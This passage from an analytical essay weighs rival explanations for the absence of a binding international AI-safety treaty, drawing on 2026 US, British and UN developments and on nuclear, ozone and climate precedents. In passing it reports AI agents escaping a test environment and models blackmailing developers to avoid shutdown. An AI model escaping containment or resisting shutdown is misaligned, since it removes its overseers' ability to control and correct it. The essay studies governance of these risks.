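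This request was easier for a government to accept than the six-month pause that scientists had demanded in 2023, because it did not require anyone to stop. It also addressed the companies' prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that slows down alone falls behind, and so pointed to the kind of joint gain Haas had in mind. The company endorsements gave the letter political weight, but they also made it harder to separate expert advice from the companies' interests.

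Washington came closest to the international effort in its dialogue with China, which officials had in mind before the letter appeared. WIRED reported in June that Bessent had been waiting for the domestic order before exploring a similar framework with Beijing.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to Geo News. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, told NBC about their own fears. Both had moved to METR, a nonprofit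 that measures whether AI systems could threaten society.

Politicians of both parties responded to the warning within days. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington had to "wake up". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, while Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, called for a meeting of senators to discuss the danger. These responses are the best evidence from the year that a warning can raise demand for advice. As in Britain in 2023, the warning apparently carried more weight because it came from people building AI.

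The September warnings put pressure on work that was already under way in Congress, which limits how much they can explain. In July, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Reuters that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks". The same month, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by accredited auditors. Klobuchar wanted companies to test their models with "government experts", which would give some specialists a permanent role, though not necessarily the ones who had given the warnings.

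*3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) lists other bills, including a Secure AI Development Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. Members disagreed about how far rules should go and feared losing ground to China. Some senior Democrats also privately preferred to wait until after the midterm elections, when they expected to control the House. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with independent verification, because AI was likely to move faster than government could.

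### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered Congress the most detailed programme. In an essay in June, days before his company's models went offline, he argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the withdrawal, Anthropic repeated that it supported giving the government this power, but only through a transparent law.

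In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

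Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write rules that would serve itself. He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The charge deserves some weight because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and costly rules tend to favour large firms. Foreign policy experts also list capture among their main concerns about AI.

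But the charge doesn't fit the waiting period well, because the wait would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The existing arrangement is also open to capture, perhaps more so. In May a venture capitalist's call helped stop an order, and in June calls from companies led officials to remove another company's product. A published law with outside assessors would at least let other people see who had asked for what.

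Amodei's plan is mixed evidence for the theory. It contains ideas that independent safety researchers had developed, such as outside evaluation and limits on using AI to build AI. But a chief executive with a commercial interest brought it into the national debate, which made it easier for Sacks to dismiss.

### Britain and the United Nations

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes a warning that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

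This fits Haas's theory better than anything that happened in Washington. Burnham adopted the safety researchers' explanation of the danger, including AI self-improvement, in a country where their colleagues hold lasting posts. The heads of the AI Security Institute had also written to Burnham in November. The letter does not prove that they supplied the idea, and Britain had wanted to lead on AI safety since 2023 for reasons of its own. Burnham also chose the easier course. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

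Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked states on 7 September to agree on red lines that AI must never cross. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI which escapes its test environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". The first example matches OpenAI's accident, and the second matches behaviour that companies had found in their own tests. Türk spoke the day before Coxon's warning, so the warning cannot have prompted the speech. Scientists had been asking for red lines since 2024, and Türk, an international official, repeated the idea with specific examples. He asked the Human Rights Council "where is the action?", but he has no power to make rules himself.

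### Would a worse accident do more?

Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts how several possible events, including a serious AI accident, would affect the governance of AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 70% thought a serious accident would make rules more coherent across countries, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding treaty. Their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, overstates this result by saying that more than 70% considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents judged what an accident would do if it happened, and did not rank it above every other cause.

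The sample is also heavily skewed. The council recruited mainly among its own members and partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Only 17% of respondents worked mainly in AI or computer science. The answers show what people close to American foreign policy expect, and many of them share Haas's view of shocks. Only 9% thought an accident would have little effect on governance. Even so, more than 80% expected governance to remain fragmented in 2035, and respondents thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to a binding global agreement.

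The survey closed five weeks before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. That accident injured nobody, so it was a mild test of what the respondents had in mind, and it led to one state law and no common rules between countries. A deadly accident would put governments under much more pressure to act. But events in June suggest that American officials would still call the security agencies and the companies first. Independent scientists would probably have the most influence where they already held posts or had written a proposal that a frightened legislature could pass.

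## Rival explanations for the lack of a binding international agreement

No treaty yet obliges a state to limit the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Council of Europe's convention is about human rights, and the promises that Trump and Xi made in 2026 bind neither government. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that a leading state would lose a great deal by holding back frontier AI. No safer substitute exists, and the loss would be larger if a rival carried on. Disagreement among the experts adds to the problem by leaving governments unsure whether restraint is worth the loss.

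The table lists five explanations that people often conflate, each with a prediction that the others do not share.

| Explanation | Claim | Its own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agreement | Experts disagree too much about causes and remedies to tell governments what to sign | Obligations follow when experts converge, even if costs and rivalries stay the same |
| Great-power competition | States that compete for power set expert advice aside | Rivals refuse restraint even when it is cheap and their experts agree |
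| Costly restraint | Holding back costs too much and has no cheap substitute | Governments reject expensive limits even without a foreign rival, and accept cheap ones even with an enemy |
| Industry ties | Experts depend on the companies they want to regulate, which softens or discredits their advice | Independent experts ask for more and win more |
| Too little time | Treaties take years and the warnings are recent | Obligations accumulate at about the pace of earlier treaties |

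The case of AI alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all five conditions are present: the experts disagree, the leading states are rivals, states appear to have much to lose from restraint, many experts have worked for AI companies, and the public warnings are less than four years old. Earlier attempts at cooperation had different combinations of these conditions.

### Kalish on the United States and China

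In his April 2025 thesis, Kalish attributes the lack of a binding international agreement to great-power competition. He argues that in the United States, political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and renewed interest in using AI for strategic advantage ended the Biden administration's early openness to safety regulation. In China, the state backed principles of AI ethics and gave some experts institutional roles, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that states can sideline even a strong community of experts when its programme conflicts with their pursuit of power and technological dominance.

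The argument explains why two very different political systems arrived at a similar result. But both of Kalish's countries are great powers in the same race, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without the race. Several of the causes he lists are domestic, too. The Chinese Communist Party would want ideological conformity from chatbots even if the United States did not exist, and American companies have their own reasons to oppose regulation. Kalish also treats the AI safety community as robust, although its members have no accepted way to settle their main dispute.

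States outside the race offer a rough check on the rivalry explanation. If rivalry were the only obstacle, friendly countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan could have bound one another to limits on frontier AI, but they have not. The EU's 27 members do share a binding law, which fits Kalish's view better. Neither fact is decisive. A treaty without the United States and China would cover few of the leading developers, so the friendly countries would give up investment for a small gain in safety. Their inaction may therefore reflect this trade-off more than rivalry.

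### What nuclear rivals agreed to

The Cold War is a harder test for Kalish's explanation. If competition always overrode advice, the United States and the Soviet Union would not have limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty rested on the less obvious idea that missile defences can be dangerous. A state that had them might strike first without fearing retaliation, so its enemy would build more missiles to get through. If both sides stay vulnerable, neither gains by attacking, and both can spend less.

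In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Adler traces the treaty to an American epistemic community of strategists and scientists. Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to war, wrote one of the clearest statements of its ideas. Jerome Wiesner had directed the staff of a 1950s government study that convinced him no defence could protect Americans in a global nuclear war. In Adler's account, these experts developed their theory at home, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and Soviet leaders came to share it. Visits helped spread the idea. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*.

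This history also weakens the claim that AI experts agree too little to influence a treaty. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, so the strategists relied on abstract models, as AI safety researchers often do. The strategists were not very united either. Adler describes several factions with enough in common to oppose the same rivals, and he uses the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs. It seems to need less than Haas's definition implies, provided that its factions agree on a remedy. The arms controllers agreed on one, whereas AI experts are still divided between pauses, red lines, disclosure rules and no special rules at all. The arms controllers also had the advantage that nobody disputed what a nuclear bomb would do to a city.

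The American experts needed somebody in Moscow to listen. In *The Paradox of State Strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in changing Soviet security policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear tests and missile defence. Although the Soviet state was closed and secretive, a centralised state can adopt an idea quickly once its leader accepts it. After 1989 the system opened up, and the same activists could promote their policies more freely but had less success getting them carried out.

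Soviet scientists did not act independently of the party. In January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the party's Central Committee to propose sending a delegation to a Pugwash conference, one of a series at which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear arms. Evangelista found the letter in the committee's archive. Political supervision therefore does not rule out influence, which is relevant to the Chinese scientists in the AI dialogues.

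*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part in the 1980s contacts, explains how those contacts worked. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power three months later. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviets could hide explosions in deep caverns. In July 1986 American seismologists began setting up monitoring stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council.

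The US government moved more slowly. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. In 1996, governments finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force because nine required states, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to von Hippel and colleagues.

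Many people believe that Ronald Reagan deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War, as the publisher's description of Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, acknowledges. On that view, the scientists made little difference, because American military spending pushed the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and Gorbachev had to give way. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, rejects this view and finds Evangelista's case strong, but credits the scientists and activists with only part of the change in Soviet positions. The two explanations are compatible, since economic strain could have given Gorbachev a reason to want cuts while scientists told him which cuts were safe.

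The nuclear cases therefore show that rivalry does not always defeat expert advice, but they do not rule out the cost explanation. A missile shield was expensive and might not have worked, so each side gave up little by forgoing one. When Reagan proposed a new shield in space, Roald Sagdeev led Soviet studies that advised against copying it and recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead.

At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as power-station fuel. The deal that followed disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and brought in roughly $17 billion. The proposal can be traced to one expert, and it paid a state to disarm. AI safety researchers have not yet found an equivalent that would pay a leading developer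 or its government to hold back.

The comparison between Gorbachev and China's leaders also has a limit. A scientist with access to a leader can do more when that leader already wants to slow the race. Gorbachev wanted to slow an arms race that his country could barely afford, while Chinese leaders expect AI to make their country richer. The Carnegie Endowment found that AI safety had become a legitimate policy concern in China but came second to faster economic growth.

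### Strong consensus and weak obligations on climate

Climate change is a case where experts agree but acting on their findings is expensive. Scientists have agreed for decades that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet, but governments have accepted only weak legal duties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges nearly every government to submit a target and report on its progress, but each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

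Consensus on the cause of a problem is therefore not enough to produce strong obligations. Time and independence from industry are not enough either. The UN's climate panel has existed for 38 years, and few climate scientists depend on oil companies for their living, but this has not secured a strong treaty.

Great-power rivalry is a poor explanation for the American refusal of Kyoto. In July 1997, when no other country matched the United States in power, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would exempt developing countries from limits or seriously harm the American economy. The senators were worried about jobs and prices. The competition that mattered was more commercial than military, since factories could move to countries without limits. Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Kyoto, unlike the ozone controls, was expected to cost the United States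 more than it would gain.

A limit on AI would be easier to enforce than a limit on emissions because far fewer companies make frontier models than burn fossil fuels. But a country that limits AI may fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, which is not usually a worry when cutting emissions. Climate agreements show that when restraint is expensive, governments agree to report, meet and explain themselves, but keep the choice of how much to cut. If the cost explanation is right, a first AI treaty would probably be similar, requiring countries to report incidents and exchange test methods but not to limit training.

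### What Ikenberry's economists could settle

Haas's limiting case for expert influence is the talks on the postwar economic order. Ikenberry's *A World Economy Restored* (1992) explains that British and American officials began those talks with very different views and disagreed most sharply over trade. Ikenberry writes that State Department officials wanted to rebuild an open trading system, while many British politicians wanted to keep the preferences that favoured trade within the Empire. Economists on both sides, influenced by John Maynard Keynes, had more in common. They moved the talks towards money and exchange rates, where they could agree, and the two governments settled on a monetary order at Bretton Woods in 1944.

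Haas stressed that experts had agreed only in areas "removed from the political whirl" and that the balance of power still determined how far states followed them. Ikenberry himself gave the experts more credit, because he thought the economists changed how the two governments understood their interests and helped build coalitions for the settlement. Both readings imply that experts do best when they can move a negotiation from a subject on which politicians are stuck to one that specialists can settle.

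For AI, the equivalent of monetary policy might be the definition of a reportable incident or the method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon. Limits on training the strongest models are closer to trade policy, because they determine who gains and loses. But the monetary agreement was valuable in itself and made the later trade talks easier. An agreement on test methods would be much less valuable if no government had to act on the results.

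Bretton Woods also had a powerful sponsor in the United States, which wanted the settlement and could pay for much of it. Adler and Haas concluded in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. The United States used its power for the ozone treaty too. On AI, Britain has sponsored the experts' programme most consistently, but it cannot close off a large enough market or offer enough money to make the United States or China join.

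### An illustration of national incentives

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why a state might refuse to act alone yet gain from a joint agreement.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost a leading state 1,000 units of national welfare. Restraint would cost it 10 units, because useful products would arrive later. If a rival carried on, the state would also lose its lead, which is worth another 40. Acting alone would remove only a fifth of the risk, since the rival's systems would still be dangerous. If both states held back, they would remove four fifths. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody holds back. The state should then

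- act alone if *p* × 0.2 × 1,000 is greater than 10 + 40, which requires *p* to be above 25%
- join an agreement that both sides keep if *p* × 0.8 × 1,000 is greater than 10, which requires *p* to be above 1.25%

The next table applies these rules across the range of expert opinion. The 0.12% comes from sceptical forecasters, 5% is the median of the large survey of AI researchers, 20% comes from the concerned forecasters, and about 50% is Geoffrey Hinton's figure. I added 1% to fill a gap. The estimates concern somewhat different events, so I use them only as points on a scale.

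| Chance of catastrophe | Net result of acting alone | Net result of joint restraint | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | −49.8 | −9.0 | Neither |
| 1% | −48 | −2 | Neither |
| 5% | −40 | +30 | Joint restraint only |
| 20% | −10 | +150 | Joint restraint only |
| 50% | +50 | +390 | Restraint, alone if necessary |

With these numbers, a government that believed the sceptics would want no agreement, one that believed the median researcher would want an agreement, and one that believed Hinton would stop even if its rival did not. Disagreement across the experts' whole range therefore changes what a government would decide, but a government unsure whether to accept an estimate of 5% or 20% would make the same decision with either.

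That changes if restraint requires a larger sacrifice. Companies sell capable AI and many governments expect it to drive their growth, so 10 units may be far too low. At 100 units, joint restraint is worthwhile only if the risk is above 12.5%. A treaty is then justified under the concerned forecasters' estimate but not under the median researcher's. Disagreement about the risk is therefore a bigger obstacle when the sacrifice is larger, because a small sacrifice is justified even if the risk is low.

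Disagreement about remedies has a similar effect. If a treaty would remove only a tenth of the risk, even a government that would lose just 10 units through restraint would gain from signing only if the risk were above 10%. A government may accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to sign because nobody can show that the proposed limit would work.

The calculation so far assumes that both states keep their word. Suppose the risk is 5% and the rival holds back. A state that also holds back gains 30. If it secretly carries on, it still gains 10 from the rival's restraint and another 40 from taking the lead, for a total of 50. The two states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, which they can solve only with penalties or inspections.

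At a 20% risk, neither state has an incentive to cheat if the other holds back. Mutual restraint is worth 150 to each state, while cheating on a rival that holds back is worth only 80. Each state would keep the agreement as long as it trusted the other to do so, and inspections would matter mainly for reassurance. In this example, the incentive to cheat disappears at a risk of about 8%. If experts could convince both governments that the risk was well above 8%, they would make the treaty more attractive and easier to enforce.

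Distrust can still prevent an agreement. At a risk of 5%, a pact that holds gains a state 30, and one that the rival secretly breaks loses it 40. A state willing to keep its word should therefore refuse to sign if it thinks the chance of the rival cheating is above about 43%. This is the most plausible way for rivalry to block a treaty, because leaders can doubt that the other side will comply even when they understand the scientists. Better monitoring can reduce that doubt, as the seismic stations in Kazakhstan helped to do. For AI, inspectors can see a large data centre from outside but not what its computers are doing.

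People also disagree about the size of the loss. Those who count all the generations that extinction would prevent might put it at 100,000 units instead of 1,000. Joint restraint would then be worthwhile even at the sceptics' 0.12%, since the expected gain would be 96 units and the cost 10. Few finance ministries value the distant future this highly, so governments can accept the same probability as the safety researchers and still think the precaution too expensive.

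Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI. For the United States, the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, and giving up CFCs did not threaten a strategic lead. It could therefore ask other countries to join without first having to trust them.

### Industry ties and the passage of time

AI safety experts have extensive ties to the technology industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the movement over the past decade. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* notes that some members profit more than others from the spread of AI, which counts against treating them all as industry representatives. It adds that these differences have not stopped attacks on their motives.

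Independent experts do ask for stricter measures, as the industry explanation predicts, most clearly in their call for a prohibition on superintelligence. No government has adopted that prohibition, whereas the disclosure laws that passed had support from at least one large developer. This pattern shows that companies have power over legislators, but it does not show that ties to companies weakened the experts' advice.

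Earlier successes are stronger evidence against this explanation. Some of the leading arms control strategists worked at the RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force had created and paid for. Many engineers on the ozone treaty's technical panels came from industries that used CFCs. In both cases, the experts' connections gave them information and a hearing that outsiders lacked. Such ties probably make AI experts easier to dismiss, as the attacks on Anthropic show, but they rarely seem to prevent an agreement by themselves.

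The explanation that too little time has passed is harder to reject. Thirteen years passed between the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone and the Montreal Protocol, and seven between Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests and the American law that matched it. Three and a half years have passed since the extinction-risk statement, and a binding AI treaty that took as long as the ozone one would arrive in 2036.

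The record so far does not show obligations accumulating steadily, which weakens the explanation that a binding agreement needs more time. The EU and three American states have adopted binding laws, but the warning about catastrophe disappeared from later summit declarations and Trump revoked Biden's order. Time alone also does not produce agreement. Other conditions changed in the earlier cases, as scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer and cheaper substitutes became available, while a Soviet leader who wanted nuclear disarmament came to power. Anyone who blames the short time should therefore specify what will change. Safety researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years would also find it awkward to recommend patience.

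### How the explanations rank

The comparison cases line up best with cost, as the next table shows. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Expert agreement | Main parties | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postwar money | Strong among the economists involved | Allies | Moderate, with credit for states in difficulty | Binding agreement in 1944 |
| Missile defence | Factions with a common remedy | Enemies | Low, because shields were expensive and doubtful | Binding limits in 1972 |
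| Ozone | Strong on the cause | Mostly allies | Low, with substitutes on the way | Binding cuts in 1987 |
| Climate | Strong on the cause | Allies and rivals | High | Binding procedures, but targets that each state sets for itself |
| Frontier AI | Weak on probability and remedies | Rivals | Probably high | No binding agreement on catastrophic risk |

Across the five cases, enemies accepted binding limits when they had little to lose from restraint, while allies avoided them when they had much to lose, even with an excellent scientific consensus. Five cases cannot prove a general rule, but an explanation based on expected losses also fits events inside the United States. Domestic opposition was enough to weaken the California and New York laws, even with no foreign rival involved. The main weakness of this explanation is that no leading state has tried serious restraint, so the actual losses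 are unknown. Governments may also overestimate them, as some chemical companies did before they developed substitutes for CFCs.

Great-power competition ranks second, in a weaker form than Kalish gives it. It makes restraint less attractive because a state that holds back could lose its lead, and it makes each side doubt that the other will comply. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails for fear of losing America's lead is direct evidence of the first effect. But the ABM Treaty shows that experts can overcome rivalry when they find a limit that serves both sides.

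The third explanation is weak agreement among experts. Consensus is neither fully necessary nor sufficient, since the arms controllers succeeded despite having factions, while climate scientists achieved little binding restraint despite near unanimity. But consensus matters more for AI than it did for missile defence because the proposed limits are expensive and the experts have not settled on a remedy. The split between AI safety and AI ethics makes a common remedy even less likely because, as Roytburg and Miller describe, the two groups work largely separately, with different methods and institutions.

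The explanation that states have had too little time ranks fourth, because it fits the absence of a treaty but not the retreats. Industry ties rank last. The companies' own lobbying is part of the cost explanation, since firms resist rules that cost them money.

Most of these explanations can be true together. Rivalry gives governments more to lose from restraint, expert disagreement matters more when they have more to lose, and both rivalry and disagreement could ease with time. Kalish's claim that a robust community of experts lost to great-power politics is the exception. If AI experts never agreed on what would reduce the danger, as their competing appeals suggest, rivalry cannot be the whole reason that governments did not follow them.

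The US–China dialogue could test this ranking. A binding duty to report AI incidents would fit the ranking well, because it would cost fairly little and help both sides. If the two governments instead accepted a costly limit on training while they were still rivals and their experts still disagreed, the cost explanation would no longer rank first.
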